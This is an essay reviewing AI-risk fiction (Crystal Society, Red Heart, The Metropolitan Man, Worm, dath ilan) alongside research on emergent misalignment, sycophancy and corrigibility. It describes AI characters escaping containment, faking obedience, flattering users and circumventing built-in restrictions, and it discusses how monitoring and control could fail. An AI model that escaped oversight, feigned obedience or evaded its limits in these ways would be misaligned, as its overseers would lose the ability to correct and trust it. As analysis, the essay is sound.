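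Recent experiments on language models lend some support to the idea that one system can contain several characters. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later that year, OpenAI researchers linked this kind of change to persona-like patterns inside a model, including one associated with toxic characters. They could strengthen or weaken the bad behavior by adjusting that pattern. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues measured how far models drift from their usual helpful character and found that emotional or philosophical conversations tended to move them further than requests for code did.

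These personas are different ways for one network to behave. None of the three experiments found separate parties that keep accounts, remember favors or plot against each other, so they don't confirm Harms's design. But the experiments do make it less safe to predict a model's behavior in other situations from its ordinary behavior.

Current AI systems resemble Face alone more than they resemble the whole society. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate flattery highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training that rewards approval can produce behavior like Face's even if nothing in the model longs for approval as she does.

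### Is Face too human?

Of the novel's 815 ratings on Goodreads, 78 percent are four or five stars. The most common complaint, even among people who liked it, is that the first half is much better than the second. The early reviewer who compared strength to mental fatigue gave the first half five stars and the second three. He loved watching the siblings deal with each other, but thought that once the robot began to act as a whole, the plot could have come from many other science fiction novels. Another reviewer read the first half in a day and took nearly a month to read the second. A third recommended the first half as a tract on how hard an AI might be to contain, and called the rest optional.

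Other readers faulted the human characters. The reader behind A Very Literary Wiki read the novel twice, in 2018 and 2021, and liked the society more than the story both times. They had no patience for Zephyr, the woman closest to Socrates, and asked for "100% less conversation" between the two. One Goodreads reviewer objected to the sex between a human and the robot, though another listed it among the book's attractions.

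Readers also disagreed about the escape. One reviewer thought the scientists acted like idiots for the sake of the plot, because they should have noticed the AI's very visible way of reaching the outside world. If so, the escape is not evidence of how well real precautions would work. Another complained that Harms spends scores of pages on web protocols and still describes them inconsistently. A third called the escape well done.

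Readers also disagree about whether the AI is believable. A neuroscientist wrote that the siblings are foreign enough to be believable as AIs and familiar enough to identify with. Another admirer thought they were perhaps a little too relatable to be realistic, and a third reader almost stopped reading because some of it seemed too anthropomorphic. Harms can write stranger minds, and many of the same readers praise his aliens, who can barely communicate even through translation software and produce garbled talk about perversion, libraries and evil.

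It makes sense that Face sounds human, since her siblings made her to deal with humans. A reviewer guessed that Vista's version of events would be "unhinged". Language models also sound human because they learned from human writing, so a fluent, personable AI seems less fanciful now than in 2016.

The narration is more misleading about what produces the voice. In the novel, a stable wish in plain English explains whatever Face does, and she can usually tell the reader what it is. A real system might have no such wish, or might give a fluent account of its motives that doesn't match what produced its behavior. Each sibling also has one Purpose and knows where it ends and the next sibling begins. This makes their bargaining easy to follow, but drives in a trained network may be arranged very differently.

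Some readers thought the book described their own minds. One had been sceptical of Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats a person as a group of parts, but came to see it as at least a useful metaphor. Another recommended the novel to anyone fascinated by patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. If the siblings resemble human minds that closely, how lifelike they seem is weak evidence that a machine's mind would work the same way.

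Making Face stranger would have put off some readers, as the sequel shows. The neuroscientist who loved the first book liked the second much less, mainly because the main character had become a very different kind of being. She accepted this as a natural and logical development for an AI but found it less compelling to read about. Face's human voice gets readers to share a misaligned goal for several hundred pages, which they might have refused to do if Face had sounded like Vista.

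## Red Heart: a novel about an AI built to accept correction

*Red Heart* (2025), which Harms published nine years after *Crystal Society*, is about Yunna, the world's first *artificial general intelligence*, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The minds inside Socrates in the earlier novel hide from the scientists who might rewrite them, but Yunna's core value is corrigibility, a willingness to let the person in charge understand and change her. Harms wanted the novel to explain corrigibility to readers with no technical background. According to MIRI's page *Max Harms*, he has worked at the institute since 2017 and corrigibility is his main research subject.

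### A spy and a machine that cannot keep secrets

Chen Bai left China years ago and now works for the CIA. He goes back, poses as an expert on AI alignment and gets a job at a secret government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou, in southwest China. According to the publisher's summary of *Red Heart* (2025) on NetGalley, he expects to find a terrible weapon but instead finds Yunna, who seems to promise a harmonious future. He grows close to her and comes to worry that the Chinese and the Americans both see her as a mere tool.

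Yunna obeys her *principal*, a term from economics for the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Bai works with her but is not her principal. In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, Lunt recalls a scene in which Bai says something embarrassing and asks Yunna not to pass it on. She replies that she will tell her principal both what he said and that he tried to keep it secret.

A human friend would probably have kept quiet, but if Yunna chose which facts her principal heard, she would also be choosing which mistakes he could correct. Bai is in a particularly bad position because he is a spy, and anything he tells Yunna may reach the people he is deceiving.

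His complaint that everyone treats her as a tool also conflicts with her design. Harms thinks a safe AI should regard itself as a flawed tool and help its principal fix its flaws. Bai hopes Yunna will bring peace. That is an admirable goal, but Harms proposes building an AI that has no goals for the world.

### Why only one goal

Harms calls the proposal *corrigibility as a singular target*, or CAST. In an interview recorded in October 2025 with Rob Wiblin of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he defined corrigibility as a property that keeps the principal in control even when the agent becomes much more powerful. The principal knows what is happening, can intervene and can fix the agent's mistakes.

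In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a podcast episode from around the time of the novel's release, Harms compared a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant, who brings decisions back to the boss and mentions facts the boss may have missed. Accepting shutdown is only part of corrigibility, because an AI could have a working off switch and still manipulate the person who decides whether to use it. Harms also distinguishes a corrigible system from one that is merely too weak to resist. Engineers can change GPT-5 at will, but he does not count it as corrigible, partly because it sometimes refuses requests, such as a request for the lyrics of a Beatles song.

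Researchers had usually tried to combine corrigibility with a useful goal. Harms thinks this fails because of instrumental convergence, which gives an AI with a useful goal, even making the world good, a reason to resist shutdown. Its makers could train it to see shutdown as good too, but then it might shut itself down immediately, or behave alarmingly so that people shut it down. It would have to be indifferent to shutdown and still do its work.

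Some goals avoid this conflict. Harms imagines "Sleepy-Bot", a superintelligence that only wants to turn itself off. It does so without hurting anybody, but it is useless. He argues that corrigibility is a rare goal that makes an AI useful without giving it a reason to defend that goal against its makers.

He also chose corrigibility because he thinks it is a much simpler idea than human values, so training has a better chance of getting close to it. And he thinks a near miss might be recoverable, because a mostly corrigible AI would let its makers correct the rest and might even point out its own flaws. He compares this to a ball rolling into a basin, with full corrigibility at the bottom. But an AI with nearly the right human values would want to keep its values, errors included.

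In "On Fleshling Safety", Klurl points out that a short word like "korrigibility" can hide a complicated idea, which counts against the claim that corrigibility is simple. Harms replies to similar doubts that he and other researchers tell matching stories about how a corrigible agent would behave. That is decent evidence that people share the concept, but robots would agree with one another too, and it is little evidence of what a half-trained network would learn.

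### What obedience costs

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives short examples for training a language model. The examples use an invented word, "anapartistic", instead of "corrigible", because Potham and Harms expect models to associate "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and with balancing many people's interests. In one example, the agent notices an open refrigerator. It closes the door because the principal can still let the food get warm later, but nobody can save spoiled food. It then tells the principal, in case there was a reason to leave the door open.

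In another example, the principal orders the agent to throw away everything in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms classify this as a failure, because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. They also count it as a failure when an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. Harms accepts that even when ordered to build a biological weapon, a corrigible AI should check repeatedly that its principal understands the consequences and then build it.

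The outcome therefore depends on the principal. Harms has suggested that the AI follow the consensus of about five people, chosen by various governments for their wisdom and stability. He says the strategy is doomed if nobody can be trusted with this much power. In the novel, a secret project of an authoritarian state controls Yunna. In *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, a reviewer who read *Red Heart* mainly for its treatment of corrigibility found its discussion of having several principals frustratingly brief. The reviewer thought it implied, without much argument, that most people might have to give up any influence over the leading AI.

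Potham and Harms propose certifying principals, auditing what they do, and setting technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. Building such a limit into the AI's own motives would give it a second goal, which CAST is meant to avoid. A separate system that blocks dangerous requests would fit the proposal better, but somebody would have to control that system too.

It is also not always clear what counts as the principal's will. One reader of Harms's proposal imagined an AI that learns to change people's preferences by showing them a series of images. The AI would have to recognize this as manipulation and not as the principal changing his mind, but the two might look the same in training until the AI became clever enough to manipulate people this way. Harms agreed that this was the murkiest part of the plan.

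### How a near miss could fail

Harms gives the example of an AI that cares 99 percent about corrigibility and 1 percent about paperclips. When Wiblin asked which goal would win, Harms said the answer isn't known.

Whether the AI escapes depends on how it adds up its goals. Suppose 99 percent of its goals favor obedience and 1 percent favor making paperclips. If staying obedient is worth 1 to the larger part and escaping is worth *P* to the smaller part, the AI does better by escaping when *P* is more than 99 (0.01 × *P* > 0.99). The AI stays if *P* can never exceed 1, but if each paperclip adds to *P*, a galaxy full of them easily outweighs the other 99 percent.

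Yudkowsky doubts that training could get even that close. He calls corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning it goes against what a mind learns as it becomes more capable. He compares it to training a system on ordinary arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception but would probably lose it on unfamiliar problems. For example, even a corrigible robot should learn to protect its circuits from damage, and that habit could spread to protecting them from engineers. Harms takes the objection seriously but says no published experiment has demonstrated the effect.

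Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who debated him on Doom Debates, agrees that corrigibility is an excellent target. But he objects to finding and patching incorrigible behaviors one at a time. An engineer who stops an engine from grinding may have fixed the fault or only the noise. The engineer can normally run the engine to find out, but nobody can safely test a superintelligence that way.

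Harms has come to accept much of this. He now thinks the basin metaphor makes the job look too easy, because a small improvement in corrigibility might require a very different mind, and a large redesign could move the AI out of the basin. Without a much better theory of how minds work, he expects developers to stop finding flaws long before they have fixed them all.

He has also withdrawn his mathematical measure of corrigibility. It was supposed to reward an AI for giving people power, which he defined roughly as how much better things go for them when their actions express their own values instead of someone else's. In simplified form, the AI maximizes the average of

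*v*(*f*(*w*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*w*, *w*))

Here *v* and *w* are two sets of values drawn at random, and *f*(*w*, *v*) is the outcome the AI produces when a person has values *w* but gives the orders that someone with values *v* would give. The formula scores each outcome by *v*.

In a simple example, a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. When *v* and *w* are the same, the two terms cancel. When they differ, an obedient AI scores 1 − 0 = 1, so its average is 0.5. A second AI obeys orders that don't match the person's real wishes, but burns down the kitchen, at a value of −10, when they do match. It scores 1 − (−10) = 11 when *v* and *w* differ, so its average is 5.5. This AI gets the higher score even though it would usually burn down the kitchen, since people usually order what they want.

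Harms had warned from the start that the formula was unreliable, and he now recommends keeping it only as a cautionary tale. The error does not refute CAST, which does not need a formula. But it shows how a definition that seems to reward obedience can reward the opposite. The researchers who read Harms's work before publication also missed the error.

### Experiments still to be done

When Harms spoke to Wiblin in October 2025, essentially no experimental work had followed his proposal, and there were no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it. The June 2025 paper by Potham and Harms is a plan for experiments and reports no results.

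They propose training models of increasing size, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to see whether the models stay corrigible as they become more capable. In one test, the principal tells the model to be helpful, harmless and honest with other people, then gives it an instruction that conflicts with this. A corrigible model should follow the new instruction. Other tests would give the model chances to escape, gather resources or fake obedience. These tests would be cheap compared with building a frontier model. A failure would be informative, but a pass would be harder to interpret because the model could have learned what the testers reward.

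AI companies have instead tried mixing corrigibility with other values. Under Anthropic's guidelines, for example, its model Claude Opus 4.5 is meant to cooperate with human oversight and also have good values. Claude's behavior is therefore better evidence about the combination Harms warns against than about corrigibility alone.

### Believable to whom?

Lunt found *Red Heart* more believable than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story. The novel avoids bioweapons, boiling oceans and intelligence that works like mind control. Lunt thought it would do more than Yudkowsky and Soares's book to make an ordinary reader take the risk seriously. But Lunt did not find the AI's corrigibility believable, since nobody knows how to instill any specific value in an AI.

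In the comments on *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, a reader objected that *AI 2027* contains no superhuman persuasion and that its bioweapons hardly matter to the plot. Lunt answered that Yunna seems like a difficult enemy whom the hero could in theory beat, whereas other stories have a god whose research no human can follow. The reader thought a real superintelligence would be more like the god, and Lunt replied, "I probably agree." So the possibility of beating Yunna, which makes the novel convincing, may also make it less accurate about the most powerful machines. But Harms told Lunt that he had pictured a less powerful AI, a model around the size of a future "GPT-6.5", in an alternate timeline that begins in October 2023.

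The *Book review* also found the novel mostly realistic and welcomed it as a complement to the "excessive gloom" of Yudkowsky and Soares. The secret project gets ahead through many small efficiencies, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have done. The reviewer mainly complained that characters say Yunna is improving quickly, but her trainers are almost never surprised by something new she can do. Another reviewer, an AI safety researcher who disclosed a friendship with Harms and an ideological incentive to promote such books, wanted to see more of how something like ChatGPT turned into Yunna.

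The advance praise on NetGalley comes largely from AI researchers, including Nathan Helm-Burger, who had collaborated closely with Harms on the corrigibility research. Their praise is good evidence that people in the field find the technical details plausible, but weaker evidence of how the book reads to anyone else.

Readers disagreed about how accurately the novel portrays China. Lunt admired the portrayal but admitted to being unqualified to judge it. A commenter called it inaccurate and said that a heart-to-heart about moral philosophy with your Communist Party boss would be "actually insane", though some heavy drinking after work might have made it more plausible. Harms responded by citing Chinese readers who had seen the book before publication. Alexis Wu, a historical linguist and translator who grew up in China, praised the novel for depicting the country's habits and tastes knowledgeably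 and without making them exotic. Another early reader accused Harms of having a secret Chinese co-author. Such readers can vouch for everyday detail more easily than for how officials talk inside a secret laboratory, which few of them can have seen.

### What Yunna can and cannot show

Potham and Harms's training examples are a few lines long and include the right answer. They mostly involve an agent and its principal, so they show little of what life would be like for everyone else. *Red Heart* follows Bai, who likes Yunna but cannot rely on her. Unlike a list of desirable traits, the scene with his secret makes clear that a perfectly corrigible AI is loyal to one party, and that most people will not be that party.

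The novel cannot show that training would produce an AI like Yunna, because Harms chose what she wants. Her good behavior also cannot show whether she is truly corrigible, because a machine waiting for a better opportunity might behave the same way.

The ending leaves room for this doubt. The reviewer who is Harms's friend wrote that a novel about artificial general intelligence has two obvious endings, utopia and everyone dying, and that Harms finds a more interesting one. The *Book review* suggests that he wanted to emphasize how much luck a good outcome would take. One commenter on Lunt's review found it realistic that the developers would end the story believing they had probably succeeded, and guessed that they would be about 80 percent confident. The commenter added that the developers' confidence doesn't tell readers how confident to be, and that Yudkowsky, in the same laboratory,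 would surely still think the AI was probably not corrigible.

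## The Metropolitan Man, Worm and other superhero and fantasy allegories

In *The Metropolitan Man* (2014), Alexander Wales's retelling of Superman, Lex Luthor can neither inspect nor change the alien, whereas Yunna's makers can inspect her and, at least for now, change her. Superman appears in Metropolis in 1934, fully grown and apparently indestructible, and begins stopping crimes and rescuing people. Luthor, an industrialist who made his fortune from a factory lubricant, praises him in public and secretly looks for a way to kill him.

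*The Metropolitan Man* is about living with someone who could kill everyone and whom nobody can stop. That is why people who worry about AI read it, along with other superhero and fantasy fiction, even though it has no computers or AI in it.

### Two million dead on average

Luthor doesn't need to believe that Superman is evil. His argument goes roughly like this:

- Superman could kill everyone on Earth, and nobody could stop him once he started.
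- He seems kind, but nobody can be sure that he will stay kind. He might go mad, make a terrible mistake or turn out to have been pretending.
- A small chance of losing everyone is as bad as losing a great many people for certain.
- Anyone who wants to remove the danger must act while Superman is still friendly, because afterwards it will be too late.

TV Tropes quotes Luthor's version of the third step, in which odds of a thousand to one come to "an average of two million dead." About two billion people were alive in the 1930s, and a thousandth of that is two million.

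Superman's looks make Luthor more suspicious. He accepts that Australia's marsupials came to resemble other mammals after millions of years apart, but he can't believe that evolution on another planet produced a handsome man with blue eyes, or gave legs to something that can fly. If the face is a disguise, as it turns out to be, the kindness could be one too.

His thousand to one covers the whole danger. If the danger instead comes round every year with the same probability *p*, the formula for holding out against CelestAI's requests applies again, and the chance of escaping for *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With some assumed values of *p*:

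| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of escaping for 10 years | For 30 years | For 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

If Superman had a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, most people would feel safe for the rest of their lives, but humanity would probably not survive a century. This is the strongest argument for Luthor's alarm, since nobody knows how long Superman will live.

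But the table's figures are calculated as if Luthor learns nothing from watching Superman. Suppose that Superman is equally likely to be reliable, and never turn on people, or unstable, with a 2 percent chance of turning on them each year. The danger in the first year is still 1 percent. But the chance of getting through a century is now 57 percent, because a reliable Superman stays safe however long he lives. Fifty years without an attack would also lower the probability that he is unstable from 50 percent to about 27 percent.

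Superman's good behavior is better evidence of good motives than the same behavior from an AI being tested in a laboratory. Luthor could reply that an impostor would behave well too, but Superman has little reason to pretend, since nothing seems able to hurt him. The AI has a strong reason to pretend because its makers can still delete it.

### The rest of the calculation

Luthor's two million is the expected cost of leaving Superman alone. He also needs the expected cost of attacking him. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *f* the chance that the attack fails, and *r* the chance that Superman kills everyone after a failed attack. Let *H* be the number of people who die in the course of the plot, and *B* the number who die later because Superman is no longer there to save them. The attack saves lives on average only if

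*pN* > *frN* + *H* + *B*

where *p* is now the total chance that Superman kills everyone if left alone. Take Luthor's one in a thousand for *p*, and suppose that the attack has a 10 percent chance of failing and that a failure has a 2 percent chance of enraging Superman enough to end the world. The attack then costs four million lives on average, twice as many as it saves, before anyone counts *H* or *B*.

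*B* could also be large. If Superman saves a hundred people a day, he saves two million in about 55 years, and he could save far more if he stopped chasing bank robbers. Wales explored this in another story, *A Common Sense Guide to Doing the Most Good*, where Superman auctions his time in five-minute blocks. He sells 278 blocks a day at about a million dollars each, earning roughly $100 billion a year.

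Luthor would naturally answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations. If another hundred billion people might live, a one in a thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of a hundred million lives, and *B* looks small by comparison. A Goodreads reviewer hoped that somebody could steer Superman towards saving more lives than his existence put at risk, but thought this might be impossible with the future of humanity at stake. But a failed attack could also cause extinction, so counting future generations makes the decision depend almost entirely on whether *fr* is smaller than *p*. Luthor would need to be extremely confident that his plan wouldn't provoke the disaster he fears.

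Luthor can't be very confident, because he is plotting against Superman, who can hear any conversation in the city and see through anything but lead. One reader quoted on Fanlore thought that Luthor won only through great luck, and that a million other things could have happened.

### The story's case against Luthor

Early in *The Metropolitan Man*, Wales shows how Luthor gets what he wants from people. Luthor admits to the journalist Lois Lane that he is building an orphanage partly to get a chance to talk to her. He wants the small details about Superman that she left out of her articles. When she says that nobody can buy her, he offers to get the Equal Rights Amendment through Congress, having found out beforehand what to offer. He repeats her own opinions on women's education to her, then watches for signs that he has done it too perfectly.

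Luthor does to Lois roughly what CelestAI does to Lars, though with a human's resources. He could easily be the story's misaligned optimizer, since he tries to minimize one quantity and treats everyone he meets as a means to that end.

Lois is also afraid of Superman, who can watch her at any moment and plainly likes her. He tells her that he spends every waking second "trying not to break your fragile little bodies". He means to show how careful he is, but she also learns what would happen if he stopped. She ends up spying on him for Luthor, and bitterly regrets it once she understands how Luthor has used everyone.

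Luthor's plot kills hundreds of people. He also arranges the death of Martha Kent, Superman's adoptive mother, even though he fears that a mentally unstable Superman would threaten the planet. Superman responds by locking her killer, Floyd Lawton, in a private jail and bringing him food and water.

Luthor was right that Superman could break, but Superman kills only one man, and under extreme provocation. The victim is Willie Calhoun, a crime boss who has set out to enrage him and whom the courts have just acquitted again. One of Calhoun's earlier schemes killed several children, which shocked even Calhoun.

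Near the end, Superman offers to work with Luthor for the good of humanity, and Luthor uses the opportunity to kill him. Lois confronts Luthor about his crimes but has no proof. He goes on to exploit Superman's alien technology for his own purposes. Lawton slowly dies in his cell because nobody else knows to feed him. Luthor is on the way to replacing Superman as a being who answers to nobody.

Superman's offer makes the killing hard to defend. Until then, Luthor could believe that he had to choose between killing Superman and trusting him completely. A Superman willing to cooperate might have agreed to safeguards, such as letting several people hold kryptonite, the mineral that can hurt him. That would have given humanity something like an off switch, though Luthor would have been a terrible person to trust with it. More than a year after the story ended, fans of rational fiction were still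 debating what Superman should have offered.

The story has 1,014 ratings on Goodreads, 83 percent of them four or five stars, but readers are divided about Luthor. Some find him hard to argue with, and one asked why everyone acts as if he were the bad guy. A reviewer on TV Tropes loved the character but thought that turning down a reasonable offer exposed him as a villain, and disliked the ending because Wales seemed to approve of Luthor. Another reader replied that Luthor's fear of Superman going rogue was only an excuse for hating him. A Goodreads reviewer became more skeptical of Luthor on a second reading, after noticing that he did no notable charity work before Superman arrived.

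In his own summary, Wales calls Luthor the "villain protagonist", which is some evidence that he didn't mean to endorse Luthor. Luthor is still right that a being like Superman would be a real danger even if he meant well, but it doesn't follow that a private citizen should murder him.

### Where AI comes into it

In his summary, Wales calls Superman an "alien god" and doesn't mention machines. The audiobook's maker, answering a listener on HPMOR Podcast, described the theme as the ethics of godlike power, including how to weigh the risk of genocide against the good Superman does and the harm of a covert campaign against him. The audiobook's theme music is a song about someone whose power grows until he can end the world, and the maker left listeners to decide whether it fits Luthor or Superman.

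The comparison with AI came from readers. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in June 2025 that the story, like most of what she had been reading, made her think about AI, and that Superman stands in for "anything powerful yet hard to understand". That summer, The Fandomentals (2025) quoted James Gunn, director of that year's *Superman* film, as saying that his Luthor looks at Superman the way artists look at AI. But Gunn's Luthor has worked for his achievements and resents a newcomer who did nothing to deserve his abilities, while Wales's Luthor fears that everyone will die and calculates the chance of it.

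A twist in Wales's story reveals that Superman is an artificial being made from data about people. The real Kryptonians looked like a cross between a spider and an eel and lived on a dark planet covered in black water. Their ship scanned Earth and built Superman to suit what it found. A language model is also made from human data, and it raises some of the same doubts about what lies behind a familiar manner. But a farm couple brought Superman up as their son, and nothing in the story suggests that his affection for them is fake.

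### Scion and Dragon

In Wildbow's *Worm*, the danger Luthor fears is real. The heroine, Taylor Hebert, is a bullied teenager who can control insects, in a world where thousands of people have powers. The first and strongest hero is Scion, a silent golden man who has spent about thirty years rescuing people almost nonstop.

Scion is one of a pair of vast aliens that travel from world to world. They break off pieces of themselves and attach them to the inhabitants, who gain powers and use them to fight each other. The aliens learn from the fighting, then collect the pieces and destroy the planet to power the next journey. They hope to find a way to survive after the universe runs out of energy. They don't hate people, but have no use for them beyond testing powers.

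Scion's partner died on arrival, which left him with no plan and nothing to do. He rescues people because a homeless man once told him to help them. Much later, a serial killer, Jack Slash, suggests that he might enjoy destruction more, and Scion tries it and kills a large part of humanity. His thirty years of good deeds reflected what he had been told to do and were almost no evidence of what he cared about.

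The secret organization Cauldron knows what Scion is and has been preparing to fight him. Its leaders kidnap people and experiment on them to create more superhumans. Like Luthor, they commit atrocities to save the world, but they have much better evidence that it needs saving. But Wildbow leaves room to doubt whether their cruelty helped enough to justify it, since many of the people they end up needing have good reason to hate them.

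Scion is a living creature in *Worm*, so reading him as a misaligned AI adds something to the text. *Worm* also has an actual AI, Dragon, who is among its kindest characters. Her creator, Andrew Richter, an inventor with superhuman talent, was so afraid of what she might do that he built strict limits into her. She can't run two copies of herself, create other AIs or rewrite her own code, and she has to obey the legal authorities. Richter dies before the main story begins, leaving nobody with the authority to loosen the limits. Most people in the story think she is a reclusive woman who designs machines.

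The obedience rule troubles Dragon because it would force her to serve a tyrant who took power legally. A corrigible AI such as Yunna has the same weakness if the wrong person controls her. Dragon's limits also make her slower and weaker when she is trying to save lives in emergencies. Her partner, Defiant, gradually helps her get around them. Saint, a mercenary who has found Richter's tools for monitoring her, then decides she is too dangerous and uses the program Richter left for killing her. He does this shortly before Scion turns on humanity and people need her most.

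Wildbow made Dragon good, and readers know it because they have seen her thoughts. Saint hasn't seen them, so he can't tell whether she is a good AI escaping unfair limits or a bad one escaping necessary limits. His decision has terrible consequences, but they don't prove that a real developer should remove an AI's restrictions, because the developer, like Saint, couldn't tell which kind of AI it was.

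### The Vow that binds Harry

Harry is the dangerous one at the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Voldemort has heard prophecies that seem to say that Harry will destroy the world. He intends to kill Harry, but he doesn't rely on a single precaution against a prophecy. He first has Harry swear an Unbreakable Vow, a spell that permanently prevents a person from breaking a promise. (Harry then has to escape, a problem that Yudkowsky set his readers as a puzzle.)

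The Vow forbids Harry to destroy the world or risk its destruction. If he has no good alternative, he may choose a smaller destruction over a greater one. He may also set the Vow aside if following it seems likely to end the world, but only with the honest agreement of a friend he has confided in. Voldemort has already brought Harry's friend Hermione back from the dead so that Harry will have someone sensible to consult.

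The Vow is better designed than the 107 precautions in "Failed Utopia #4-2" because it specifies the outcome to avoid and leaves Harry to work out which acts might cause it. It also requires him to check his reasoning with someone else before he uses the exception. After Voldemort's defeat, the Vow stops Harry from being careless with dangerous knowledge, and he realizes how reckless he might have been without it.

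In the novel, the Vow is a spell that a villain uses on a boy, and the text doesn't present it as a lesson in constraining an AI, though readers naturally see it as one given Yudkowsky's other work. As engineering advice, it would leave out the hardest part. The spell makes Harry follow his own honest understanding of the promise, and he already understands "the world" and "destroy" much as other people do. Nobody knows how to bind a machine's motives to a sentence so securely. The Vow also can't be revised, so any mistake in its wording would last as long as Harry does, which makes it nearly the opposite of corrigibility.

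### A god who asks first

Wales wrote about unlimited power again in *Worth the Candle*. According to Fanlore, the web novel ran from 2017 to 2021 and came to 1.65 million words. A teenager grieving for his best friend finds himself in a fantasy world that seems to combine all the *Dungeons & Dragons* games they played together. He finally gains a god's power over it, and the epilogue shows what happens to everyone else.

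The old world ends in a few minutes. An intelligence that now runs all of reality sends every person an avatar, or personal representative, to explain. A farmer asks for a stack of gold to test the offer and gets it at once, but learns that gold and his crop are worthless. His avatar asks before curing an old pain in his knee and says she will ask before making other changes. He can stay on his land or move to one of several heavens, including one where people still have to work. She can't lie to him and won't read his mind without permission.

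These rules are much better than the ones Hanna gave CelestAI, but they don't settle every case. A mother demands her dead son back, and her avatar says it will take about three hours because his father and others who knew him have a say. She asks to skip the wait, and the boy immediately appears in front of her.

A university teacher is more critical. An avatar walks into his lecture and makes his students vanish one by one, so that other avatars can talk to them separately. He points out that nobody asked the students, and that power can coerce people even when nobody uses it, because they know somebody could. The avatar doesn't deny this. She says the imbalance of power was unavoidable and that it seemed better to be open about it.

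One LessWrong reader called the epilogue of Wales's novel the best utopian story they had ever read and, with Wales's permission, adapted it for people who hadn't read the rest. The reader liked the idea in it that flaws would remain even with unlimited power, and that some people would prefer the old world. They recommended it to people hoping for a good future with superintelligent AI. In the novel, the power comes from magic and belongs to a human whose character readers have followed for more than a million words. The epilogue is therefore useful for thinking about what to ask of a superintelligence, but it doesn't explain how to get one that would agree.

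### What a superhero can stand in for

The teacher's complaint also applies to Superman. A reader on MetaFilter wrote that Wales's Superman tries to be the best person he can be, but the difference in power distorts his relationships and makes him a threat. Lois can't turn him down without wondering what he might do. This part of the allegory works well because the weaker party's situation would be much the same whether the stronger one was a Kryptonian or an AI.

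Scion's opaque motives also have a parallel in AI risk, as does having only one chance to act. Luthor can't rehearse his attack on Superman, and a government that lost control of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt either.

The comparison is much less useful for deciding what AI developers should do. Superman and Scion arrive fully formed, so the characters can't delay making them, train them differently or examine earlier versions. The main choice left is whether to attack. This makes caution look worse than it often is, because Luthor has to murder somebody who has done a great deal of good, while a company can postpone an AI without killing anyone. Delay may still harm people, such as patients whom the AI could have helped to cure, and that harm belongs in the calculation as *B* does in Luthor's.

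An AI can also be copied. The danger from Superman ends when he dies, but an AI might be running in a thousand places. If each of a thousand systems independently had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. Exact copies wouldn't be independent, since a situation that led one to cause a disaster would probably lead the rest to do the same. But developers can also use copies to test a system in thousands of situations, which nobody can do with Superman. Richter's ban on copying helps Dragon fit into a superhero story, because it means she can be in danger like anyone else.

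Superheroes also tend to be less intelligent than their powers would allow. The TV Tropes reviewer who disliked the ending points out that Superman can think through three days' worth of regret in less than a second, yet fails to see Luthor's last move coming. In *Worm*, the alien that did the planning died on arrival, and people defeat Scion by tormenting him with the likeness of his dead partner until he stops defending himself. A superintelligence might have no such grief to exploit, and would have looked for its own weaknesses before anyone else did.

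## Dath ilan: a civilization competent enough to handle AI

Dath ilan, a world Yudkowsky invented in 2014, is his picture of a civilization that notices the danger of AI early and organizes itself to survive it. Most of the stories so far leave one inventor, one spy or one laboratory to deal with the danger, and Lex Luthor plots alone because nobody in the Metropolis of 1934 has the job of deciding what to do about Superman.

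Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan in an April Fools' Day post, in which he claimed to be an ordinary man from that world who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body and was passing off its common knowledge as his own ideas. He later rebuilt the setting on the premise that the median dath ilani is Yudkowsky. Glowfic writers call such a setting a *medianworld*. Alignment Forum's *Medianworld* defines it as a world with the same spread of human personalities, shifted so that you are in the middle. Glowfic Wiki lists a similar invention from 2020 by two other authors, but Yudkowsky's threads made the exercise popular in 2021.

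According to Alignment Forum's *Dath Ilan*, the world has a billion people, an average IQ of 143 by Earth's standards, and technology no better than ours. Its single world government holds an annual festival to rehearse its own overthrow. People freeze their dead in the hope of reviving them. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* notes that only one thread takes place partly in dath ilan, so readers learn about it mostly from travelers describing home. The most talkative is Keltham, the hero of *Project Lawful*, a very long glowfic that Yudkowsky wrote with lintamande.

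### The emergency assembly

A few generations before the stories take place, the head of the Keepers calls the world's nine Legislators to a secret meeting. The Keepers are an order trained much more strictly in reasoning than anyone else, and they manage *infohazards*, ideas that do harm when they spread. The head Keeper and the Legislators then summon the 324 Representatives, the next layer of government, to a closed emergency session. She tells them that the universe has proved more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that Civilization must turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

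She asks them to slow or halt several major technologies, and to allow far more electronic surveillance to enforce this. She also asks that about a fifth of the world's cleverest people pretend to retire or burn out, then work on a secret project. She doesn't explain why, because telling 324 people before anyone has a way to contain the secret would add to the risk. She doesn't name the danger, but when somebody asked Yudkowsky what dath ilan's biggest problem was, he answered, speaking as a native, that he assumed it was artificial general intelligence.

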